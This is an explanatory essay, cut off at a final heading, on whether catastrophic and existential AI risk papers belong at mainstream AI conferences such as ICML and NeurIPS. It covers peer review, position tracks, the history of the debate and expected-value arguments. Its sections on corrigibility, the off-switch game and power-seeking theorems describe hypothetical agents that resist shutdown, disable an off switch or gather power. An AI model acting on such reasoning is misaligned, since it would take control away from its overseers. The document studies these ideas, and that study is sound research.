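# Whether existential and global catastrophic risk from AI belongs in mainstream AI conference research

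## The question and how AI conferences choose papers

In July 2025 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that AI could gradually take over people's roles in the economy, culture and the state until humanity had permanently lost its influence over all three. It relies on argument and presents no new algorithm or experiment, and AI researchers disagree about whether such a paper belongs in the field's main conferences.

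The disagreement extends to every catastrophic-risk paper, meaning one whose stated subject or motive is a worldwide catastrophe caused by AI. The conferences at issue are the large, general, peer-reviewed meetings whose proceedings count in a researcher's career. They include ICML, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the general AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI, and the meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Some researchers think a field should study the worst its products could do. Others answer that claims about extinction cannot meet a scientific standard, or that they draw attention away from people AI harms today. A third group takes a middle position and would accept some of this work on conditions, or give it its own venues.

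### The risks and the fields

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including permanent loss of control over its future. It differs from other risks because the harm would be irreversible. For that reason, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, count a permanent dystopia as existential even if nobody dies. Another example would be AI systems permanently escaping human control.

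A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe worldwide harm that humanity might survive and recover from. An example is an engineered pandemic that kills millions, started by someone who used an AI system to help design the pathogen. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a bad enough pandemic of this sort could also threaten humanity's existence, so the line between global catastrophic and existential risk is not sharp.

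AI safety research is research on preventing misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend), misuse and loss of control in capable AI systems. Only part of the field is explicitly about catastrophe. Work on adversarial robustness, for example, is meant to make models resist inputs that an attacker has altered to fool them. It is a standard part of safety research, but a paper on it need not mention catastrophe.

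AI ethics research studies the harms AI systems do to people and groups now, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. In a much-cited 2018 study, Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial software that classifies gender from photographs made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The field also has its own large conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, whose program chairs reported a record 985 full-paper submissions in 2026 (FAccT, 2026).

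Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, do not accept this division. They argue that any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI should count as safety research, including studies of bias, and they criticise the habit of defining the field by catastrophic risks from future systems. They also argue that the definition matters because a discipline's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with and whom politicians consult as experts. These effects grow stronger once journals, conferences and funders organise themselves around those boundaries.

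### Why conferences carry more weight than journals

In most sciences, journal articles count most towards a job or a grant, but in AI conference papers usually do. This is partly because a conference paper is a full publication that comes out on a known date. ICML 2026, for example, closed submissions on 28 January and announced decisions on 30 April, and accepted papers go into a permanent proceedings series. Conferences also offer an audience. In 2026 the NeurIPS journal track brought in 88 papers that three machine learning and statistics journals had already accepted, and NeurIPS (2026) gave "increased visibility" as one purpose of the track. This is only indirect evidence of conferences' standing, but researchers who already have a journal publication evidently still gain something from a place at the conference.

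AI conferences have grown. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. Researchers whose subject these conferences reject can still publish elsewhere, but they lose readers, and the younger ones also lose the CV entry that employers look for first.

### From submission to decision

ICML's procedure for 2026 is typical. Authors submit an anonymous paper of at most eight pages, plus references and appendices, and are not told who reviews it. Reviewers are other researchers, many of whom have submitted competing papers. They first mark the papers they would like to read. The conference then assigns each paper an area chair (a senior reviewer) and four reviewers, at least three of whom must deliver a proper review.

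ICML reviewers rate each main-track paper from 1 to 4 on soundness, presentation, significance and originality, then recommend a decision on a scale from 1 to 6. ICML also instructs them to judge soundness separately from impact, so a modest paper can be sound, and a paper with an important idea has to meet the same technical standard as any other. A reviewer should therefore not fault a proof because they find talk of extinction far-fetched, or excuse a weak experiment because they think extinction is the most important problem in the world.

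The authors reply to the reviews, the reviewers discuss the paper with the area chair, and the area chair writes a meta-review, which summarises the judgement and recommends acceptance or rejection. ICML tells area chairs to rely on the content of the reviews, not just the average score. Its general standard is to accept a paper that is technically sound, well written, not redundant, and useful to at least some of the community. A senior area chair then compares recommendations across several area chairs and reviews the borderline cases. In *ICML 2025 Area Chair Experience*, leimao (2025) describes a meeting with a senior area chair, who asked technical questions, some of them difficult, about papers that leimao was hesitant to accept. At the end, ICML brings in the program chairs, who are responsible for the whole programme, to discuss the proposed decisions.

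Area chairs have most of the discretion over which papers are accepted. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) tells them that their judgement "largely determines our program". NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the program chairs often accepted papers that an area chair had defended against the reviewers, and rejected some highly rated papers after an area chair had found serious faults.

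Area chairs have heavy workloads. NeurIPS had 1,663 of them in 2025, or about 13 submissions for each. leimao (2026), *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, reports that one ICML area chair was assigned 16 papers and found the load hard to manage. The NeurIPS program chairs also conceded that their reviewers may lack the background for newer topics, which even experienced people find difficult. A paper on the erosion of human control over institutions draws on economics and political theory, which few machine-learning reviewers have studied. Whether such a paper is accepted probably depends more than usual on who is assigned to it.

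### Tracks, workshops and invited talks

The main track publishes original technical results and carries the prestige the conferences are known for. In 2025, NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of its 21,575 main-track submissions, or 24.5%. Conferences choose a small share of accepted papers for a talk or a highlighted poster, and authors list these distinctions separately.

A position track takes papers that argue for a view about what the field should do or believe. ICML opened one in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. Wagstaff (2024) posted the call under which the gradual disempowerment paper was eligible, *ICML 2025 Call for Position Papers (due Jan. 30, 2025)*. The call contrasts position papers with research papers, which report advances already made. Reviewers judge how well a paper supports its position, and ICML instructs them on its current review form to disregard whether they agree with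 it. Accepted papers enter the conference proceedings.

The prestige of a position paper is less settled. ICML requires its title to begin with the word "Position", so anyone reading a publication list can see that it isn't a technical result. The first NeurIPS position track accepted only 40 of 496 papers, about 8%. This rate is far lower than the main track's, but it is a poor measure of quality. NeurIPS (2025) explained that the organisers had deliberately kept the number small to give each paper more attention, and had turned away some papers with high scores. For 2026 the organisers aimed to bring acceptance closer to the other tracks' practice, and NeurIPS (2026) acknowledged that standards for position papers "are still forming".

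A workshop is a smaller meeting on a single theme, attached to the conference. The conference reviews the proposal for the workshop. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals and typically leaves each workshop to advertise any call for papers itself. Many workshops do not publish proceedings. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's announcement, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, for instance, invites work at any stage, including papers still under review at NeurIPS. A workshop is therefore a good place for an unfinished idea, but a workshop paper is a weak credential. The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, 2026) lists its 94 main-conference papers at NeurIPS separately from its 16 workshop papers. The distinction is less clear outside the field. The Korea Times (2026) headlined a story about two workshop papers *LG Uplus advances smartphone AI with breakthrough papers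 at top global conference*.

Invited talks are the scarcest of these places. Organisers choose the speakers, nobody reviews a paper, and a large part of the conference may attend. NeurIPS (2026) announced 13 invited speakers across three cities for its 2026 programme, on subjects that included the ethical and social effects of AI. An invitation is a high honour and shows that the organisers think the subject is worth hearing about, but it does not certify the speaker's claims.

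### Three kinds of catastrophic-risk paper

Some papers motivated by catastrophic risk offer a technical result that a reader can assess without having an opinion about extinction. An example is debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. One system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person who could not have checked the answer alone judges which system won.

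Other papers report an experiment in which a system behaves in a worrying way. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues reported a case of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. This observation is easy to check, but its implications for far more capable systems are open to argument, and a reviewer has to decide how much the authors may claim about them.

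The remaining papers argue about how a catastrophe could happen, how likely it is, or what should be done about it. Carlsmith's 2021 report on whether power-seeking AI poses an existential risk and the paper on gradual disempowerment are two examples. Reviewers have to assess the argument about catastrophe in these papers because there is nothing else in them to review.

Whether a paper belongs therefore depends on its kind and on the place its authors have in mind:

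| | Main track | Position track | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical result | Yes, if sound and new; the motive can stay in the introduction | No; organisers send new methods to the main track | Yes, if it fits the theme |
| Experiment | Yes, if the claims stay close to the evidence | Only as support for a recommendation | Yes, often at an early stage |
| Argument about the catastrophe | Rarely; the track expects experiments or theory | Yes, if well argued | Yes, if the organisers want it |

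Some papers fit more than one row. An early proposal for controlling advanced systems may have little data behind it. The main-track handbook of NeurIPS (2026) has a category for such risky ideas with preliminary results, though it includes a warning that the bar will be high. If an experimental paper ends with two pages on human extinction, a reviewer could reasonably ask the authors to cut only those pages.

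### What "belonging" can mean

People who ask whether this work belongs may be asking any of three questions. The first is eligibility, or whether a paper falls within the track's scope and should go to reviewers. Chairs decide this, sometimes by rejecting a paper without review. The second is merit, or whether the reviewers and the area chair should accept the paper after reading it. The third is priority, or whether the field should give this subject more space, money and talent than it gives to others.

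Main-track reviewers rate the significance of each paper, but the review form has no question about how the field should divide its effort. Conferences set priorities mostly elsewhere, for instance when they pick invited speakers or when NeurIPS, with a limited number of rooms, seeks a balance of research areas among its workshops. Competition for space in the main track is weaker than it looks. NeurIPS accepted fewer papers in 2025 than its venue could hold, and its program chairs wrote that space had played a negligible role compared with scientific merit.

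The same researcher can give different answers to these questions. One may think the gradual disempowerment paper is eligible and well argued, but still want the next hundred doctoral students to work on medical imaging or on bias in hiring software. Another may consider extinction the most urgent problem and still recommend rejecting a paper on it because the experiment is poor.

Much of the dispute comes from mixing these questions. A critic who says that the field should attend to present harms first is making a claim about priority, which gives a reviewer no reason to reject a sound paper. A supporter who points out that ICML lists safety among its topics has shown that safety papers are eligible, but not that any particular one is good. The appearance of a position paper at ICML doesn't prove that the field now accepts its conclusion, because under ICML's rules the reviewers did not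 have to agree with it.

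## How catastrophic risk entered the conferences, up to 2022

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, all established researchers, including Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, Sebastian Thrun and Andrew Ng. AAAI asked them to respond to worries that people might lose control of intelligent computers. It traced these worries partly to films and science fiction and to the statistician I. J. Good, who had suggested that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".

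The panel conferred by email and telephone for several months and met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had debated the safety of recombinant DNA in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, warned against taking the comparison too far. The biologists had met during a moratorium on a rapidly advancing technique, whereas AI researchers openly called their own field's progress somewhat disappointing.

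In this interim report the two chairs described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The group that dealt with these concerns suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and focusing on shorter-term problems. It still saw value in research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems. Some panelists also wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion properly, which would make its likelihood easier to judge. Another group recommended research on how criminals and hostile governments might use AI in malware, although the panel did not yet know of any case.

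The report is good evidence of what prominent researchers thought in 2009, but weak evidence about the risk itself. Horvitz and Selman gave no probabilities and few reasons for the panel's scepticism, and they did not say how many members dissented.

In July 2009, the panel's chairs and six of its members presented highlights of their discussions at IJCAI, in a one-hour invited session called *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures*. Loss of control was therefore on the programme of a large AI conference well before the technical papers described below, but the speakers did not have to submit papers, and the panel mostly thought the danger was remote.

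In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings, which came from outside AI, alarmist. Five years later, he thought, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work. This is one participant's impression, but Horvitz's interest had evidently lasted too. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced that new long-running study of AI's effects on society back to the panel.

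### Ideas from outside the field

The outsiders had meanwhile been making their warnings more precise. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) describes most thinking on the subject before 2000 as extremely speculative. In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom began to treat a future AI system as an agent that maximises expected utility, meaning that it always takes the action with the best average outcome by its own measure. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that such agents would tend to gather resources and protect themselves whatever their goal, since a system that no longer exists can't achieve anything.

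Burden and colleagues point out that humans do not obviously maximise a utility function, so an intelligent machine might not either. But by assuming that it would, researchers could turn a fear about the future into a mathematical problem and prove under what conditions a maximising agent would stop people from switching it off.

Soares and colleagues presented an early paper on corrigibility, meaning a system's willingness to let people correct it, at a workshop of the 2015 AAAI conference. Burden and colleagues summarise the difficulty as choosing how much utility an agent gets from being shut down. An agent that gets too little resists shutdown, while one that gets too much behaves badly on purpose so that somebody shuts it down. An agent that is exactly indifferent to being shut down has a reason to take large risks, because it can force a shutdown whenever a gamble goes wrong.

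### Two papers on the off switch

Orseau and Armstrong presented the problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* at the 2016 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a smaller and more specialised meeting than NeurIPS or ICML. The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect rewards. In their example, a robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside. These shutdowns make going out less rewarding than the designers intended, so the robot learns to stay inside. Another system might learn to disable its off button for the same reason.

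Orseau and Armstrong called a system safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody would interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, already has this property under some conditions on how often interruptions occur and how thoroughly the system explores. Q-learning estimates the value of the best next action, even if an interruption forces the system to do something else. A similar algorithm, Sarsa, learns from the action that actually follows, so interruptions distort its estimates, but a small change fixes this. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn to act well in a very wide class of environments but that no real computer could run.

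Orseau and Armstrong mentioned catastrophe only indirectly. In their introduction, they wrote that "some people" worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown, citing Omohundro and Bostrom, and they offered their idealised agent as a counter-example. A reviewer who thought the worry absurd could still have accepted the paper, since its theorem shows that resistance is avoidable. Newspapers were less restrained and wrote about Google's "big red button" for stopping dangerous AI.

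Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, which IJCAI published in 2017, asked when a machine would have a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game a robot considers an action whose value to a person, *U*, it does not know. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth zero), or announce its plan and wait. A rational person who knows *U* lets the robot proceed when *U* is positive and switches it off when *U* is negative. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

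Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E stands for the average over what the robot believes. This can never be negative. If the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10, acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because the person blocks the bad cases. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone because the person's decision gives it information.

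The result depends on both the robot's uncertainty and the person's competence. A robot that is certain of *U* gains nothing by waiting, and if the person sometimes chooses wrongly, it does better to ignore them. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that doubts its own estimates too much becomes useless. The researchers acknowledged that if the robot could learn about *U* in some other way, it might have reason to disable the switch until it had done so and then decide whether to act.

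"The Off-Switch Game" is a little more open about the larger worry than Orseau and Armstrong were. It opens with a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing called machines that outthink people a "new danger", and it notes in brackets that its two players could represent the human race and all AI systems together. It does not mention extinction. Its funders included the National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, the last two of which support work on catastrophic risk.

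### ARCHES and the reasons for the silence

In June 2020 Andrew Critch, of the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger, of the Montreal institute Mila, published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a long report that raises human extinction in its first paragraph. Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They listed related agendas, including *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014) and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), but objected that such documents set out technical problems without examining how the problems could end in extinction.

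They suggested four reasons:

- Existential safety involves so many people, present and future, that a single researcher finds it a hard goal to pursue.
- Computer scientists had no habit of writing about the possible harms of their inventions.
- Most work relevant to existential safety also bears on smaller problems, and researchers prefer to explain it by the smaller ones because they are concrete.
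- The idea first became popular as science fiction, and sensational press coverage put some academics off.

Critch and Krueger offered these as possible explanations and did not test them. The preference for smaller problems fits the two off-switch papers well, since they discuss a warehouse robot and a toddler. It also means that the number of papers naming extinction understates how much relevant work the conferences had published. Critch and Krueger called the overlap with present-day safety and ethics work "a feature, not a bug", because it gave people in that field and people worried about extinction something to collaborate on.

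Critch and Krueger quoted a 2018 proposal from a group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing, that peer reviewers should require papers to consider their negative effects as well as their benefits. They tried to set an example by going through 29 research directions, from explainable AI to preference learning, and describing how each might reduce the risk of extinction and what harm it might do. They did not try to show that extinction was likely. Their report, ARCHES, was free-standing and far too long for a conference submission.

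### A theorem about power

Critch also co-wrote a paper, published at NeurIPS in 2021, on a central step in the argument for catastrophe. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked whether Omohundro's claim about self-protection and resources could be proved. They used Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards along the way. They defined a state's power as how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across a wide range of possible rewards. Money gives a person power in this sense because it helps with many goals, and being tied up takes power away.

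The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose one action leads to a dead end and another leads to several places where the agent could stay. If a set of rewards makes the dead end best, swapping its reward with that of one of the other places makes the second action best. Every set of rewards that favours the dead end therefore has a counterpart that favours keeping options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a sequel by Turner and Tadepalli, illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. The player can end up dead, with a cherry or with an apple, and there are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Dying is best in two of the six and surviving in four. Since designers often represent shutdown as a dead end, Turner and colleagues concluded that agents maximising their average reward would tend to avoid shutdown in many such models.

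"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" discussed catastrophe more directly than the off-switch papers had. Its introduction mentions Marvin Minsky's story of a machine that turns the planet, people included, into computing equipment to prove a mathematical conjecture. It also cites critics such as Yann LeCun, who regard such fears as anthropomorphism. The text, revised in January 2023, makes "no claims" about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible. But it does conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, and it acknowledges that there was not yet a formal understanding of when power-seeking would disempower others.

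This theorem is far from describing a real system, because it covers only finite models and agents that act perfectly. It also counts all the rearranged rewards equally, whereas designers try to pick a good one. In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the post in which he had presented the result. He called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gave an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training. The episode shows a limit of admitting the subject as mathematics, since reviewers can check whether a proof is valid, but a valid proof may reveal little about whether the danger is real.

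### NeurIPS 2022

The sequel by Turner and Tadepalli appeared in the main proceedings of NeurIPS 2022 and dropped the assumption of perfect agents. It concerns any retargetable decision procedure, meaning one that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing its settings. Turner and Tadepalli proved that if each setting leading to a narrow set of outcomes can be redirected in several distinct ways towards a broader set, then most settings lead to the broader set. Staying alive usually keeps more outcomes within reach than dying. They argued that more capable training methods would be more retargetable, and so might eventually produce agents that seek power in the real world. They speculated that such agents "would take power from humanity".

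That is a plain statement of existential risk in a main-track paper, and the authors labelled it as speculation. The theorems do not depend on the forecast, so reviewers could accept them even if they doubted it.

The same conference hosted a workshop on machine learning safety. Its organisers believed it was the first at a top machine learning conference to emphasise and explicitly discuss existential risk. The corrigibility paper had appeared at an AAAI workshop seven years earlier, and the 2009 IJCAI session had covered loss of control, but neither AAAI nor IJCAI is specifically a machine learning conference. Most of the workshop's topics were ordinary: robustness to attack, monitoring models for unexpected behaviour, aligning them with human values, and using machine learning in areas such as cyberdefence.

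The prizes were more unusual. The organisers offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk. These explanations had to engage with existing arguments for the risk or with strategies to reduce it. In the same year, Hendrycks and Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* proposed a method for producing such explanations.

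The prize money encouraged researchers to discuss existential risk, countering the habit Critch and Krueger had described of explaining safety work only by its smaller uses. But it also made the number of workshop papers discussing existential risk a poor measure of how seriously the field took it. Someone with a paper on robustness had a financial reason to find a link to extinction, and someone who saw no link had little chance of that prize. The requirement to engage with the arguments would have discouraged empty paragraphs, but a paper could meet it without its authors believing what they wrote.

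By the end of 2022, researchers could publish theorems about shutdown and power-seeking at IJCAI and NeurIPS and say in those papers, at least briefly, that they worried about humanity losing control. Papers whose main contribution was an argument about catastrophe had no comparable route to publication. ICML rejected a catastrophic-risk paper in 2023 and did not create a track for position papers until 2024.

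## The case for giving catastrophic risk a place

Supporters give five main arguments for admitting catastrophic-risk papers to mainstream AI conferences. Most were first made about AI researchers in general or about how to handle risk, so applying them to conferences takes a further step of reasoning.

### The responsibility of builders

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) wrote that "the AI community must own the risks and work to mitigate them". He argued that AI researchers are trying to build machines that match or exceed human intelligence, and that succeeding with current methods could be catastrophic. In his view, people who set out to build something are responsible for working out what happens if they succeed, so AI researchers should study the worst outcomes of their work. A supporter of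 catastrophic-risk papers would add that this research belongs at the mainstream conferences where AI researchers publish their other work.

Russell attributes the risk to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so a capable enough machine will do damage pursuing an objective that leaves something out. He calls this "simply bad engineering". If he is right, the fault lies in methods that the conferences publish, and replacing those methods is ordinary technical research.

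He also argues that safety is in the field's own interest. Nuclear engineers who plan for accidents are not "against electricity", and nuclear power shows what an industry loses when its safety fails. From 1991 to 2010, the world added about a tenth as much nuclear capacity per year as it had just before the Chernobyl accident.

A person can accept this responsibility and still doubt that it falls on a conference. A doctoral student who improves the reading of brain scans is not building superintelligence. A company that trains the most capable systems may have a duty to tell the public about their dangers, but it would not follow that NeurIPS must hold a session on extinction.

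The philosopher Huw Price replies to this in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA handled the warning badly, but it had people whose job was to weigh it. AI had no such institutions when Price wrote, so he concluded that, for the time being, the responsibility had to fall on any institution able to influence the discussion. He was thinking of the journal *Nature*, but a leading conference can also influence the discussion. His reply is weaker now that governments have backed an international scientific report on AI safety and the United Nations has set up a scientific panel, although neither the report nor the panel reviews individual research papers.

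### The people who can check the premises

Arguments about catastrophe depend partly on technical premises, such as the claim that training can produce a system with goals nobody intended, or that such a system would resist shutdown. Judging these premises takes detailed knowledge of how AI systems learn. The people with that knowledge submit to and review for the main AI conferences, so authors who rely on such premises should have to present them there.

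The objections Russell had read or heard at conferences included the claims that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world, and that no machine has ever killed millions of people. If experts reason this loosely in conversation, writing a formal paper for reviewers might make them more careful. But his examples also suggest that skill in machine learning does not make someone a good judge of catastrophic risk from AI.

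Many of the premises are not about machine learning at all. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, published a set of questions and answers on catastrophic risk on his website, in which he breaks the danger from rogue AI into four statements:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system that a midsize company could afford.
- B: if so, somebody will deliberately instruct such a system to do something catastrophic.
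- C: if A is true, somebody will instruct such a system in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if A is true and B or C happens, existing defences will protect us.

AI researchers are well placed to judge A and much of C. B is about human malice, and D depends on computer security, public health and government. Bengio himself warns that the exercise takes expertise in several areas besides AI. That is a good reason for a conference to recruit reviewers from those areas, but not to leave AI researchers out, since an expert on pathogens cannot judge A.

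### Bommasani's proposal for NeurIPS

Rishi Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, distinguishes producing evidence, summarising it, and forming a consensus, by which he means general agreement among experts based on accumulated evidence. NeurIPS already produces evidence and does a little summarising. When he wrote, he thought no genuine mechanism existed for forming consensus. He argues that NeurIPS should provide one because it has the widest attendance in the field (more than 16,000 people in person in 2024) and the strongest reputation.

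His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which selects its authors for expertise and for balance between regions and disciplines. They reach agreement by discussion rather than voting, and where they can't agree, they state their uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods. Governments edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

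Bommasani proposes three modest trials. NeurIPS could appoint a working group that meets throughout the year. It could run a one-year special track for papers that survey scientists' views or analyse conflicting evidence. It could also hold debates at the conference on questions where researchers disagree, and survey its community before and after the meeting.

The proposal only partly addresses catastrophic risk. Bommasani's two examples are which tests of AI models deserve trust and how a law should pick out the models it covers, for instance by the computing power used to train them. Both matter to anyone worried about catastrophe. He mentions, for example, that experts might find they have no biosecurity test they all accept. But neither example requires NeurIPS to take a view on how likely a catastrophe is.

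He mentions extreme risks mainly as a difficulty. Critics say the IPCC's search for agreement favours numerical estimates of expected outcomes, which can push aside more extreme possibilities. Extreme risks are also where AI experts disagree most. A researcher worried about extinction might therefore do better with an ordinary paper, which needs the support of a few reviewers, than with a process that needs most of the field to agree. The debates and surveys would suit the subject better because they can record disagreement without settling it.

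Bommasani expects many people at NeurIPS to object that policy is not the conference's job. He replies that its scope has always grown. A paper on human feedback for multicultural alignment won an award there in 2024 and would have been unthinkable at the first meeting in 1987. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks catastrophic risk is out of scope simply because it is unfamiliar. He is less convincing about industry's influence. NeurIPS depends heavily on industry funding, and industry has an interest in what policymakers hear. He thinks the conference can handle this much as it handles reviewers' conflicts of interest, but stepping aside from its funders would be much harder for NeurIPS than stepping aside from one paper is for a reviewer.

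### A small chance of a very large loss

The best-known argument rests on a principle that Price sums up as "big bang, low bar": the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be for people to reasonably disregard it. Extinction would be about as bad as a failure can get, so people should take the risk seriously and study it unless somebody can show that its probability is extremely low.

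To show how small a risk is enough to warrant concern, Price compares the risks that engineers accept elsewhere. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than one shuttle launch in 100,000, while the engineers whom Richard Feynman surveyed put the real risk at about one in 100. Commercial aviation is far safer, with about 100,000 flights a day and roughly three serious accidents a year, or about one per 10 million flights. Price offers this rate as a "very crude upper bound" on the risk anyone should accept from a technology that threatens the whole species. He adds that the burden of proof falls on those who would set the concern aside, because a mistake on their side would do far more harm.

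Even a small chance of catastrophe can justify research. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that AI kills all eight billion people. The expected loss, meaning the probability multiplied by the number of deaths, is eight million lives. If a $100 million research programme removed a thousandth of that risk, it would save 8,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each, which is cheap by the standards of public safety spending.

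If the chance is one in 10 million, the expected loss falls to 800 lives. The same programme then saves 0.8 of a life, at $125 million per life, and the money would do more good elsewhere. So a small probability can be enough to justify research, but there is a minimum. That minimum also depends on how much the research would reduce the risk, which Price's principle leaves out, because a programme that achieves nothing is a waste however large the danger.

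In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika give a reason to keep working on a risk that is already small. They count reliability in nines, so a system that works 99% of the time has two nines and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. If civilisation faced a constant 1% chance of permanent catastrophe each year, it would last 100 years on average. One more nine would cut the yearly chance to 0.1% and extend the average to 1,000 years, and each further nine would multiply the average by ten again. They acknowledge that the constant yearly chance is a simplification.

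None of this is a reason to accept any particular paper. Suppose two papers propose ways to stop an AI system from resisting shutdown, one with a valid proof and the other with a mistake in the second line of its proof. The probability of extinction and the eight billion lives at stake are the same for both, so they can't help a reviewer choose between them. The papers differ in how much they would reduce the risk. The flawed one wouldn't reduce it at all, and could do harm if engineers trusted it. A reviewer has to check the proofs, as with any other submission.

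The argument from large losses applies to two of the three questions about belonging, eligibility and priority, but not to merit. It doesn't justify a lower reviewing standard for papers on extinction, because wrongly rejecting a good one usually only delays the research. The authors can post the paper online, improve it and submit it again.

### Invented probabilities

The obvious worry is that this reasoning can justify anything, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. In the usual story, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. However unlikely you think this is, the stranger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet looks worthwhile on average. Similarly, anyone could demand research money for a far-fetched disaster by claiming it would be big enough.

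Price thinks this point is reasonable in general but not relevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". Hendrycks and Mazeika, for instance, cite estimates of a few per cent over the next century. Price also admits that any practical answer has to depend on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm, so it matters how far AI researchers share the concern and how reliable their estimates are.

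The mugging works only because the stranger can keep raising the reward. If we count only people now alive, the loss from extinction is limited to eight billion lives, and the imaginary research programme above stopped being worth its cost well before the probability reached zero. Also counting everyone who might live in future removes most of this protection against the mugging, because the possible loss then has no obvious limit. Supporters of catastrophic-risk papers would do better to base their case on the present population, since eight billion lives are enough for it.

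The remaining objection is that the probabilities are made up. Price replies that risk managers always have to work with rough judgements, and that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either. This is true, but those engineers were judging an existing seal that they had designed, whereas nobody has built a superhuman AI system of the kind Bengio describes.

A better reply is to break the guess into parts. Bengio combines the probabilities of his four statements like this:

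risk = *P*(A) × [1 − (1 − *P*(B)) × (1 − *P*(C))] × (1 − *P*(D)).

The middle part is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. A worried reader might give A 50%, B 20%, C 50% and D 90%, for a risk of 3%. A doubter might give A 5%, B 10%, C 5% and D 99%, for a risk of about one in 14,000. That is still about 700 times Price's aviation figure, though the comparison is loose because his figure is for a single flight.

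These numbers are invented, as any would be, and a more determined doubter could choose smaller ones. But the formula shows what the two readers disagree about. Their estimates differ by a factor of ten on whether superhuman AI is coming soon, by another factor of ten on whether our defences would fail, and by a factor of only about four on misuse and misalignment together. Researchers can write papers about each of those premises, and a reviewer can judge such a paper without estimating the probability of extinction.

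### Arguments that circulate without review

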